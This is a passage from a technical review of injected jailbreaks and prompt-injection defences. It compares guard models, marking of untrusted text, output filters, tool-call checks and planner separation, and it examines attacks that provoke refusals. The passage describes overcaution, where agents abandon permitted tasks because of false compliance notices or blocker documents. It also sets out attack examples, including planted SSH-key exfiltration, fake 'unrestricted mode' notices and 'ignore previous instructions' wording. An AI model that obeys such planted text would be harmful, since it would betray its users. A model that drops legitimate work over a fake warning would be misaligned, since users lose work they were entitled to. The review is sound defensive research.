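The near-100% rates don't prove that such texts are common, because each attack had to defeat only one defence. A text that beats Meta-SecAlign might fail against a model with stronger refusals. However, the defences may share a weakness. Nasr and colleagues observed that their automated attacker usually got past trained defences by imitating system-level instructions. Their example is StruQ, so it is unclear how far this applies to Circuit Breakers. If it applies to both, the same kind of text could defeat a model with both kinds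 of training.

### Four models and four kinds of request

A decisive experiment would train four copies of one model, with neither kind of training, each kind alone, and both together. Researchers would then test every copy on all four combinations of source and task, which makes 16 measurements. The table shows what should happen to the model's compliance if each kind of training teaches only its own rule:

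| Training | User, permitted task | User, forbidden task | Stranger, permitted task | Stranger, forbidden task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Refusal only | Same | Lower | Same | Lower |
| Hierarchy only | Same | Same | Lower | Lower |
| Both | Same | Lower | Lower | Lowest, unless the same texts defeat both |

Lower compliance in the first column would mean the model had become less useful. Hierarchy training would be protecting against jailbreaks if it lowered compliance in the second column, and refusal training would be protecting against ordinary injections if it lowered compliance in the third.

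The last column shows whether the two reinforce each other. Let F₀ be the success rate of injected jailbreaks against the untrained copy, and F_R, F_H and F_RH the rates with refusal training, hierarchy training and both. If each kind of training reduces success by the same factor whether or not the other is present, then

F_RH = F_R × F_H / F₀

Suppose F₀ is 40%, F_R is 8% and F_H is 4%. The formula predicts 0.8% for the copy with both kinds of training. A measured rate near 4% would mean that refusal training had added almost nothing to hierarchy training. In 1,000 attempts, a rate of 0.8% would give about 8 successes and a rate of 4% about 40, a difference large enough to detect.

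The copies should start from a model that can follow instructions but has had neither kind of training, and each should receive the same total amount of training, with ordinary examples making up the difference. The system prompt shouldn't contain a safety policy, since every forbidden request would then become a test of the hierarchy. The tests should use the same jailbreak wording whether it comes from the user or from a document, and both training sets should exclude that wording. When a stranger's forbidden request fails, the researchers should record whether the model ignored it or refused it, because ignoring it is a success for hierarchy training and refusing it is a success for refusal training.

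Researchers would need to repeat the tests with attacks adapted to each copy of the model. A fixed list of attacks would show how the safeguards handle known attacks, but finding out how hard it is to write a text that defeats both safeguards would require an attacker working against the copy with both kinds of training. Few outsiders have a capable model without any refusal training, so the companies that develop capable models are best placed to run the experiment.

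## Which injected jailbreaks do filters and system design catch?

Besides training the model, developers can put safeguards around it. Each safeguard examines only part of what passes through the system, so it can miss an attack that would be obvious at another point.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three blog posts and save the summary to a file. The third post contains a hidden notice, which falsely claims that an unrestricted assistant has taken over, and a request to add instructions for making a poison to the summary. A developer could try to stop this attack in six ways:

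| Safeguard | What it works on | What it meets in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the user's message | The text the user typed | An ordinary request for a summary |
| Filter on retrieved text | The third post, before the model reads it | The false notice and the forbidden request |
| Marking of untrusted text | The way the post appears in the model's input | The same text, now labelled as data |
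| Check on tool calls | Each action and its target | Saving a summary to the file the user chose |
| Filter on the output | The finished summary | Instructions for making a poison |
| Separation | Which component reads the post | A summariser that reads the post, and a planner that doesn't |

If the post asked the agent to upload the user's SSH keys instead, the tool-call check would receive a suspicious command, but the output filter might receive only a harmless summary.

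Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *SkillShield* that an input filter protects only the channels on which a developer installs it. A filter on the chat box doesn't check a web page that the agent opens later, so it misses any jailbreak injected there.

### What guard models look for

Guard models differ in what they count as an attack. Some look for harmful subjects. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, checks text against 14 hazard categories, such as violent crime. It could flag a request for poison, but a stranger's email asking for sales figures fits none of the categories.

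Meta's Prompt Guard screens text for attacks on the model's instructions. According to Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the first version classified text as benign, injection or jailbreak. Meta's example of a jailbreak is an order to ignore previous instructions and reveal the system prompt. Its example of an injection is a casual request to recommend one product over all others.

The second example shows why the injection label was hard to apply. Whether that request is an attack depends on who wrote it, and a classifier that receives only the text doesn't have that information.

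Meta removed the label in version 2, which classifies text as either benign or malicious. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* explains that the old objective, detecting text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, was too broad to be useful. Version 2 classifies text as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to succeed.

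By that definition, the product recommendation and the email about sales figures are benign. Meta's guide *Llama Prompt Guard 2* advises developers to switch to the new version and still describes it as a detector of both injections and jailbreaks. That description is accurate only for injections that contain an explicit override. Version 2 should therefore be more useful against injected jailbreaks than against plainly worded injections, although some jailbreaks also lack an override.

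Microsoft's Prompt Shields keeps the distinction that Meta dropped, but bases it on where the text came from. Developers submit the user's prompt and any documents separately, and the service classifies each one. A request to recommend a product can then be acceptable in the prompt but suspicious in a document. This depends on the developer knowing which text is which, and a web page pasted into the user's message would be checked as part of the prompt.

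### Detection and false alarms

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is one of the largest independent comparisons of these filters. It tested five dedicated detectors and 14 general-purpose models on jailbreaks and injections separately. The general-purpose models received a short prompt to judge whether the text was harmful.

| System | Jailbreaks detected | False alarms | Injections detected | False alarms |
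|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95% | 82% | 96% | 14% |
| PIGuard | 73% | 59% | 92% | Under 1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | 52% | 31% | 58% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 16% | 66% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 15% | 69% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 14% | 46% | Under 1% |

The first three systems are dedicated detectors. Their false-alarm rates for jailbreaks are high partly because Waibl and colleagues labelled prompts as harmless if they put jailbreak wording around a harmless request. A detector that reacts to the wording raises a false alarm on these prompts, while a model that judges the request can classify them correctly.

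This rule makes sense for a filter on users' messages, since a user may give a chatbot a persona for fun and then ask for something harmless, such as a cake recipe. It makes less sense for retrieved text, because a web page has no authority to give the model a persona, even for a harmless task. A developer might well want to block such a page. The detectors' false-alarm rates would probably be lower if the test counted these pages as attacks.

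The general-purpose models had the opposite problem. Waibl and colleagues asked them about harm, which gave the models little basis for flagging an injection that requested a permitted task. This may be why none of them detected more than 69% of injections. The researchers acknowledge that asking about injections might have improved the results.

The test data also has weaknesses. One of the three sets used to measure false alarms for jailbreaks puts the same harmless sentence into 836 different wrappers. Without that set, Prompt Guard 2's false-alarm rate falls from 31% to about 21%. Prompt Guard 2 caught 93% of the jailbreaks collected from real use but only 54% of those that a program had assembled from several techniques, which fits Meta's description of it as a detector for known patterns.

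Meta's own results are much better. On a private set of jailbreaks, version 2 caught 97.5% when Meta set the threshold to allow 1% false alarms, compared with 21.2% for version 1. Meta also reports that version 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks in AgentDojo, with a 3% drop in completed tasks. Meta kept the private set out of its training data, but outsiders can't check how closely the attacks resembled that data.

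False-alarm rates vary just as much with the choice of harmless text. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates of 0.6% for PromptGuard and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 on its own collection of benign prompts. A developer whose users rarely write anything resembling a jailbreak might see similar rates, but a forum for security researchers would probably see higher ones.

The benchmark by Palit and Woods, which tested tools available around August 2024, gives a less favourable picture of injection detection. They generated some attacks with Garak, a testing program that produced mainly jailbreaks, and others with PromptMap, which produced mainly injections. The table shows the results when they put the application's system prompt in front of each attack:

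| Tool | Garak attacks detected | PromptMap attacks detected | False alarms on all benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 100% | 17% | 14% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 88% | 12% | 7% |
| ProtectAI LLM Guard | 94% | 14% | 36% |
| Vigil | 76% | 7% | 4% |

The samples were small, about 118 attacks from Garak and 59 from PromptMap judging by the percentages, but the gap between their results is far too large to be chance. The false-alarm rates cover all benign prompts together, so they don't show whether jailbreak-like or injection-like text caused the errors. Palit and Woods also give a single result for Microsoft's service, not separate results for prompts and documents.

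Lakera Guard detected 17% of injections in this benchmark and 96% in the newer one. Lakera may have improved the product, but the attacks also differed. Waibl and colleagues used two public collections of injections, one from the company deepset. Palit and Woods had also tested the deepset collection and found that every tool was more accurate on it than on their own prompts without the system prompts. They suspect that some developers had used it for training. High detection rates on public injections may therefore be weak evidence that a tool will detect new ones.

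*CourtGuard* (2025) also scores injections and jailbreaks separately. When Llama-3.3-8B classified prompts alone, it detected about 60% of the injections from LLMail-Inject and 60% of the jailbreaks from another dataset, Qualifire. It wrongly flagged 13% of Qualifire's benign prompts. When several agents classified the prompts together, the false alarm rate fell by less than two percentage points, but they detected only 15% of the injections and 34% of the jailbreaks.

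Neither Waibl and colleagues nor Palit and Woods report a detection rate for injected jailbreaks. An injected jailbreak might be easier to catch than a jailbreak or an injection alone, because it contains signs of both. This is a guess, and averaging the two published rates would not test it. Attackers can also evade guard models by tailoring text to them, as Meta acknowledges and adaptive tests have shown.

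Cost and speed influence where developers put these filters. An agent may read dozens of pages for one task, and each page needs its own check. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, GPT-5.2 took about 1.25 seconds per prompt and cost $1.05 per thousand prompts, compared with 0.21 seconds and $0.07 for PIGuard. Prompt Guard 2 accepts only 512 tokens at a time, so developers have to split long pages and scan each segment.

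### Marking untrusted text

A developer can tell the model not to obey a suspicious document instead of blocking it. With spotlighting, the developer puts marks around the untrusted text and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. Wu and colleagues also describe simpler reminders to ignore instructions in external content. In another method they describe, FATH, the model tags its answers so that a program can authenticate them.

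Marks identify the source of a request, not its content, so they should work equally well for forbidden and permitted tasks if the model follows them. Role confusion is a reason to doubt that it will, and adaptive attacks nearly always got past Spotlighting. Those attacks were ordinary injections, so the effect of marking on injected jailbreaks remains unmeasured.

Wu and colleagues developed SkillShield, a defence that adds more detailed security rules to a coding agent's system prompt. They generated the rules from known attacks and tested them on six models with RedCode, a benchmark of harmful requests to coding agents. The general version of the rules reduced the success rate of harmful commands from 67.4% to 43.6%. Llama Guard 3, a separate filter, reduced it to 42.7%.

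The rules worked better against requests to write malware, reducing the average severity score from 3.37 to 0.58. That protection remained strong when Wu and colleagues reworded the requests as jailbreaks, but the protection against harmful commands weakened when the request used a persona. This suggests that jailbreak wording can undermine written safety rules, not only refusal training. But the test does not separate injected requests from users' own, so it can't show whether a persona in a document would have the same effect.

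Agents with rules based on known attacks refused an average of only 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents completed those tasks.

### Output filters

An output filter examines what the model has written, so it can stop forbidden content wherever the request came from. Instructions for making a poison are equally dangerous whether the request was in the user's message or in a blog post. The filter also doesn't need to recognise the jailbreak, which may not appear in the answer.

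Some models find answers easier to judge than requests. Waibl and colleagues gave filters 1,300 pairs of requests and answers, 1,000 of them harmful. The comparison below uses their separate tests of requests and answers:

| System | Harmful requests detected | Harmful answers detected | False alarms on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 95% | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 95% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 92% | 0% |
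| Llama Guard 4 | 70% | 82% | 3% |

These results come from plain requests and openly harmful answers written by a model with few restrictions. An injected jailbreak might put one harmful paragraph into an otherwise accurate summary, which could be harder to detect. On average, the filters caught 93% of answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only 78% of those involving harmful manipulation. An attacker who wants to mislead the victim is therefore more likely to get past the filters than one who wants instructions for making a weapon.

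Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are another example of this approach. Anthropic generates their training examples from a "constitution", a set of rules written in ordinary language. Waibl and colleagues left these classifiers out of the comparison because model providers typically run such systems around their own models and don't offer them as separate products that customers could add to another company's model.

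No filter of this kind addresses a harmful action carried out in innocuous language. For example, an agent can send a confidential file to a stranger and then report that the task is complete. Neither the command nor the report has to mention a subject on a list of dangerous ones. If the filter examines only the final answer, it runs after the file has been sent.

Developers who combine input and output filters need to know how often the output filter catches attacks that the input filter missed. *GuardrailAgent* calls this the output detection rate and measures it on jailbreaks that passed the input filter and produced an unsafe answer. The rate accounts for correlation between the two filters' failures, which multiplying their separate failure rates would ignore.

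### Checks on tool calls

A tool-call check compares each proposed action with rules about what the agent may do. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, describe a system of this kind for OpenClaw, a popular open agent framework. It writes the rules for a task before the agent reads any outside content:

1. The user states the task, and the model proposes which commands, files and internet addresses the agent will need.
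2. The user reviews the proposed rules and can change them.
3. The system adds fixed rules that the user's choices can't override, such as a ban on reading stored credentials.
4. ClawGuard checks every tool call. It allows calls on the approved list, blocks those on the forbidden list, and asks the user about the rest.

In one example, a user asks for a summary of three blog posts, and the third contains planted text telling the agent to send the user's SSH key to an outside server. ClawGuard blocks the command because the task doesn't require shell commands and because its fixed rules protect the folder that contains the key. Neither check depends on the wording of the planted text, so ClawGuard blocks the command even if the jailbreak persuades the model.

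Zhao and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks. In three of them, the planted text was in web pages and other content. In the others, it was in the descriptions of outside tools or in skill files, which give an agent instructions for a particular kind of work. The table gives the average share of attacks that failed:

| Benchmark | Source of the planted text | No added defence | With ClawGuard |
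|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Web and local content | 98.1% | 100% |
| InjecAgent | Web and local content | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| ChatInject | Web and local content | 96.7% | 100% |
| MCPTox | Outside tools | 62.1% | 89.5% |
| MCPSecurityBench | Outside tools | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| SkillInject | Skill files | 56.7% | 86.7% |

The paper's introduction claims perfect protection on the first three benchmarks, but two of the models fell slightly short on InjecAgent. ClawGuard could improve those scores only slightly, because the models already resisted nearly all the attacks without it. It helped most clearly against malicious tools and skill files, where planted instructions look like part of the task.

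Safety and convenience are harder to compare because Zhao and colleagues did not test security with real users. In their security tests, the system automatically rejected every action that needed the user's approval. Under the same policy, agents kept 87.4% of their normal performance on ordinary tasks. Performance rose to 95.1% when users could approve up to three actions per task, but real users might approve an attacker's request by mistake.

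The attacks that still succeeded did harm through the text the agent produced, which a tool-call check can't catch. In one, a skill file told the agent to give environmentally friendly websites a high score without reviewing them. Others told it to favour natural remedies over medicines or to remove paragraphs that mentioned the climate. The agent was supposed to write or edit text in all these tasks, so its tool calls looked normal.

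Zhao and colleagues say that the same six failures occurred with every model, but their results table implies five failures for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The explanation is still plausible for the weaker models, and it applies directly to the poison example, since saving a summary to an approved file satisfies the rules whatever the summary contains.

The ClawGuard paper excludes jailbreaks from its scope because they require control of the user's input or a weakness in the model. An injected jailbreak needs no access to the user's input, so it is unclear whether the exclusion covers it. ClawGuard should stop an injected jailbreak that leads to an unapproved action, but Zhao and colleagues did not test forbidden requests as a separate group. The system is not meant to stop malicious users unless their requests break one of the fixed rules.

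### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A separation design goes further by preventing outside text from influencing which actions the system takes. Zhao and colleagues describe CaMeL, which uses one model for the trusted request and another for untrusted data. In the blog example, the first model would read only the user's request and plan to fetch three posts, summarise them and save the result. The second would read the posts but couldn't add a step to the plan.

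A planted command to upload SSH keys would then have no effect on the agent's actions, even if the second model fully accepted it. But the second model still writes the summary, so if the hidden notice overcomes its refusals, the summary will contain the poison instructions and the plan will save it as the user requested. A developer would need an output filter to catch those instructions.

The separation also has to cover the second model's output. If the planner later treats that output as trusted, a delayed instruction like the one in the calendar-invitation attack can still reach the planner.

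This kind of design suits tasks that an agent can plan in advance. Zhao and colleagues consider CaMeL incompatible with open-ended agents that choose their tool calls as they go. For instance, an agent fixing a software bug may not know which file to open until it has read an error message.

### Coverage by source and task

The last table applies these safeguards to the four combinations of source and task. The first column shows the burden on ordinary users. Entries marked "Reasoning" follow from the design, but no cited experiment has tested them. The measured rates apply to the attacks in each study, and an attacker who adapts to the safeguard may succeed more often.

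| Safeguard | User, permitted task | User, forbidden task | Stranger, permitted task | Stranger, forbidden task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the user's message | Leading filters wrongly flag 0–2% of plain requests (Waibl and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 detects 91% of jailbreaks (Waibl and colleagues) | No protection, because the filter never receives the text (reasoning) | No protection, for the same reason (reasoning) |
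| Filter on retrieved text | May block harmless documents (reasoning) | No protection (reasoning) | From 7–17% of PromptMap attacks (Palit and Woods) to 92–96% of public injections for the two best detectors (Waibl and colleagues) | Possibly better, if the jailbreak wording is conspicuous (reasoning) |
| Marking of untrusted text | Little cost (reasoning) | No protection (reasoning) | Adaptive attacks beat Spotlighting over 95% of the time (Nasr and colleagues) | Same weakness, though refusal training may still help (reasoning) |
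| Filter on the output | Leading filters wrongly flag 0–7% of harmless answers (Waibl and colleagues) | Leading filters detect 94–96% of plainly harmful answers (Waibl and colleagues) | Misses harmful actions made of harmless words (reasoning) | Can catch forbidden text, but not every forbidden action (reasoning) |
| Check on tool calls | Agents keep 87% of normal performance without approvals (Zhao and colleagues) | Stops only what the fixed rules forbid (reasoning) | Stops 87–100% of attacks, depending on the benchmark (Zhao and colleagues) | Stops unapproved actions but not harmful text in an approved one (reasoning) |
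| Separation | Unsuitable for open-ended agents, according to Zhao and colleagues | No protection (reasoning) | Stops new actions but not a distorted answer (reasoning) | Stops new actions but may leave forbidden text in the answer (reasoning) |

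## Can an attacker use refusals and filters to block legitimate work?

An attacker can also plant text hoping that a model will refuse it. If the model finds a forbidden request in a document and stops working, or a filter discards the document, the user loses an answer or action they were entitled to. Security researchers call this denial of service. The attack succeeds when the planted text triggers the safeguard, so the attacker doesn't need a working jailbreak.

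Earlier, q stood for the chance that a model treats planted text as a request, and r for the chance that it then doesn't refuse. Once the model has retrieved the text, an attacker who wants to block the user succeeds with probability

q(1 − r)s

where s is the chance that refusing the planted request also ends the user's task. In the earlier invented example (q = 0.30, r = 0.02), a plain forbidden request got its answer only 0.6% of the time, but if every refusal ends the task (s = 1), it blocks the user 29.4% of the time. Stronger refusal training lowers r, which helps this attacker, so the protection has to come from lowering q or s.

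### Blocker documents

Chaudhari and colleagues had made refusal one of the five goals of their planted documents. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) studied that goal by itself in *Machine Against the RAG*. Their attacker can add one document to a RAG system's collection, edit it and ask the system questions, but doesn't know which model or retriever it uses. A business owner might plant such a document to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. A refusal is less suspicious than a false answer because it contains nothing to fact-check.

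A *blocker document* begins with the expected question, so the retriever selects it. The rest is a string of 50 tokens built by a search program, which changes one token at a time and keeps the changes that bring the system's answer closer to a chosen refusal. On six small open models, these documents blocked 28% to 73% of the questions the system had previously answered. On eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they blocked at most 13%.

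Safety training doesn't explain all of these failures. Shafran and colleagues counted any failure to answer as a success for the attacker, and the search stopped as soon as the system said "I don't know". The most vulnerable of three models scored best on one trustworthiness benchmark, which led the researchers to suggest that safer models are easier to block. Three models are too few to establish this, and the researchers found no such correlation on other safety benchmarks.

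Training against injections had mixed effects. SecAlign reduced the success rate of optimised blockers from 25–60% to 5–20%, but StruQ increased it in eight of nine comparisons. Each comparison used only 20 questions.

Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, planted text to trigger refusals. The text combines the expected question, an instruction to turn to a new question, and a forbidden question. With GPT-4, it blocked answers to 79% of the questions about one collection and 25% of those about each of two others. The rates for seven other models, all now old, ranged from 26% to 97%.

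The 79% figure is for HotpotQA, a question set on which the system failed to answer 43% of the questions even without an attack. Suo and colleagues excluded those questions, but many of the remaining answers may have been easy to disrupt. The instruction to change the subject could also have blocked some answers without any refusal. Replacing the forbidden question with a harmless one would show how much the refusal contributed.

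### Web pages and malware that provoke refusals

Some web pages deliberately trigger safety filters so that assistants won't process them. Unit 42 puts these pages in a category called "AI access restriction", which makes up 8.1% of its web detections. The category also covers other methods, and Unit 42 doesn't count each method separately.

For a time, a string of characters could make Anthropic's Claude refuse. Anthropic had published it so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that an attacker could put the string in a retrieved document, a log or a shared chat. If the software kept the string in the conversation history, Claude refused every later message too.

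Aphyr's *Blocking Claude* describes putting the string in web pages to stop Claude from reading them. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), an unverified first-person account, describes an agent whose scheduled runs ended whenever it fetched a Wikipedia talk page where someone had posted the string. According to Frichette, Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026.

In June 2026, security researchers described malware that used forbidden subject matter for the same purpose. Some development teams ask a language model to inspect software packages before installing them. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026), a post for the security company JFrog, describes a malicious package that began with text about classified weapons documents. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) explains that the text was in a code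 comment, which a computer skips when it runs the program.

Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that the comments also told the model it was in an unrestricted mode with no safety guidelines. This is jailbreak wording inside an indirect injection, but the attackers benefit if the jailbreak fails, because a refusal leaves the malicious code unexamined. Scanning software that treats a missing answer as a clean result will then let the package through. StepSecurity, another security company, says the text also told the model to ignore the code, which could help the attackers if the model obeyed instead of refusing.

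Cohen gave the same file to several models. Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis in every set-up. Gemini's filter blocked it through the programming interface, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden code. In the blocked cases, the model had started describing the suspicious code before the filter replaced its answer with a refusal. This was a vendor's test of one file, and companies often adjust their filters, so it is weak evidence about which product is safest.

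### False warnings

An agent may also abandon a task because of a warning that contains nothing forbidden. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tests this with an attacker who can write only in low-trust places, such as the text or tags of an outside document, and can't change official records, such as the document's approval status.

The tasks came from AgentAbstain, a benchmark of 263 task pairs in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. Xiao used 63 pairs involving conflicting evidence or risks that emerge during the work, and added a false notice to the versions in which the agent should act. The notice announced an urgent compliance hold and prohibited any action, but also said that it was unvalidated and came from an unauthenticated sender. In 12 pairs, the simulated software discarded the added text, leaving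 51.

Three models attempted the tasks with the original system prompt and with a "caution-first" prompt. The table shows how often each model completed a task without the notice but failed it with the notice:

| Model | Original prompt | Caution-first prompt | Completed without the notice (original / caution-first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% / 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% / 71% |
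| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% / 96% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest rate with the original prompt, though all three models' confidence intervals overlap. Gemini went from the least affected to the most affected.

Each model tried each task once per condition, so some of these failures had nothing to do with the notice. If all the tasks were equally hard, two attempts by GPT-5.4 without any notice would produce a success followed by a failure in 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 11% of pairs with the original prompt and 0.71 × 0.29 ≈ 21% with the caution-first prompt. For Gemini the figure is about 4%, so chance can't explain its 86.3%. GPT-5.4 also graded the results, including its own.

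The caution-first prompt told agents to look for warnings, holds and compliance notices, and to stop if they found any, so agents that stopped were following their developer's instructions. The increase mainly measures the harm caused by that rule, which lets anyone who can edit a document halt the agent.

In a smaller test, Xiao gave agents seven tasks involving documents under a litigation hold, where they should have stopped. DeepSeek always stopped when an explicit warning described the hold, but never when the document's record stated it as plain facts. The share of runs in which the agent stopped fell from 95% to 48% for GPT-5.4 and from 43% to 14% for Gemini. The explicit version also prohibited action more directly, so vocabulary may not be the only cause. The effect did not appear consistently in publishing tasks. An agent that relies on warning language could stop because of a false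 warning and still miss a real restriction.

Xiao's remedy, Verify-Before-Abstain, labels records by how far the agent can trust their source. When a warning comes only from a low-trust source, the agent checks it against official records and the content itself. It stops if the check confirms the risk and otherwise continues. The table shows how often agents completed their tasks despite the false notice:

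| Tasks | Model | Original prompt | Caution-first prompt | Source check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 document analysis tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| 16 publishing tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 38% | 75% |

The source check always did better than the caution-first prompt, but it had little advantage over the original prompt. Compared with the original, in document analysis DeepSeek completed three more tasks with the check, GPT-5.4 completed one more, and Gemini completed the same number. In publishing, DeepSeek completed one more, but GPT-5.4 completed two fewer and Gemini one fewer. A developer who hasn't told an agent to stop at every warning may therefore gain little from the check.

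Forging a high-trust label made little difference in document analysis, where transcripts show agents checking the official records. Changing those records made agents stop 93% to 100% of the time, which was the right response to the altered records. Xiao supplied accurate labels for the main test, but a real system would have to create and protect them. The check also didn't reliably protect confidential data. In publishing tasks that contained such data, the three models leaked it in 9 of 21 cases with the original prompt and 6 of 21 with the check.

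### Harmless documents that look like attacks

Filters can block legitimate work even when nobody is attacking. A security report may quote jailbreaks to explain them, and a guard model that reacts to the wording may flag the whole report. Unit 42 opens its article on web injections by recommending that people not give the page to an AI agent, then asks any agent that does read it to treat the content as educational. A filter could flag that request too, since it is web page text that instructs a model.

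*InjecGuard* (2024) calls this problem over-defence and attributes it to guard models that treat words such as "ignore" as proof of an attack. It introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing one to three such words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports these false-alarm rates for newer guard models:

| Guard model | One trigger word | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% | 10.62% |
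| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.54% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 2.65% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% |

The percentages imply about 113 prompts per group, so Granite's 10.62% is 12 false alarms. A security report could contain dozens of trigger phrases, so it might be flagged more often. Dedicated detectors did much worse in Waibl and colleagues' jailbreak tests. *CAPTURE* (2025) tries to reduce false alarms by adding harmless text with trigger words to a guard model's training data.

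Even a low false-positive rate matters for an agent that reads many pages. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of pages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 pages is 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%. The harm depends on whether the system drops the flagged page or abandons the task. An attacker could also exploit the filter by posting a jailbreak in a comment below an unfavourable review, so that the filter discards the review along with the comment.

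### Refusing the task or ignoring the instruction

Refusing when in doubt makes more sense for a suspected jailbreak from a user than for a suspected injection from a stranger. In a chat, the refusal affects the person who made the request, and an honest user can rephrase it. When the request comes from a stranger, the refusal affects a user who may not know the injected text exists and can't rephrase it. The stranger loses little and may have wanted the refusal. The system can also ignore the suspicious request and finish the user's task, an option it doesn't have in a chat.

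Finishing the task disrupts the user's work least, but the hostile text stays in the model's input and may still affect the answer. Finishing also requires the model to identify the source of each instruction, which role confusion makes unreliable. If a separate filter cuts off the answer, as in Cohen's tests of Claude, the model can't finish the task. An agent that ignores every warning from an outsider will also miss the real ones, so it needs a way to check them.

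Another option is to remove only the suspicious passage before the model reads it. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) recommends deleting comments from code before a model checks it for abuse. This loses little because comments don't affect what the program does. Web pages rarely separate useful and useless text so clearly, so a filter may leave the attack in place or delete information the user needs. For example, someone reading a security report may want to read about the attacks it quotes.

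The system can also tell the user what it found. Cohen recommends treating planted text as evidence that a file is malicious, and sending any file that a model refuses to analyse to conventional tools or a person. But reading reports takes attention, and an attacker can trigger false alarms until users stop reading the reports. An agent working overnight may also have nobody to ask, so waiting for an answer would still block the task.

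Developers also have to decide what happens when a guard model gives no verdict. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes planted text that imitates the format of a guard model's analysis and makes the model reason at length. In tests, the guards used 13 to 63 times as many tokens, and delays in complete systems grew by up to 148 times. If the software lets content through when the guard runs out of time, the attacker gets past the guard, but if the software stops instead, the attacker has blocked legitimate work.

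Whether an agent should stop or continue when it finds suspicious content depends on what it is about to do. If it is summarizing 30 pages and one looks suspicious, it can usually leave that page out, finish the summary and mention the omission. If a payment depends on bank details in a suspicious invoice, the agent should stop and ask, even though this lets a stranger delay the payment.
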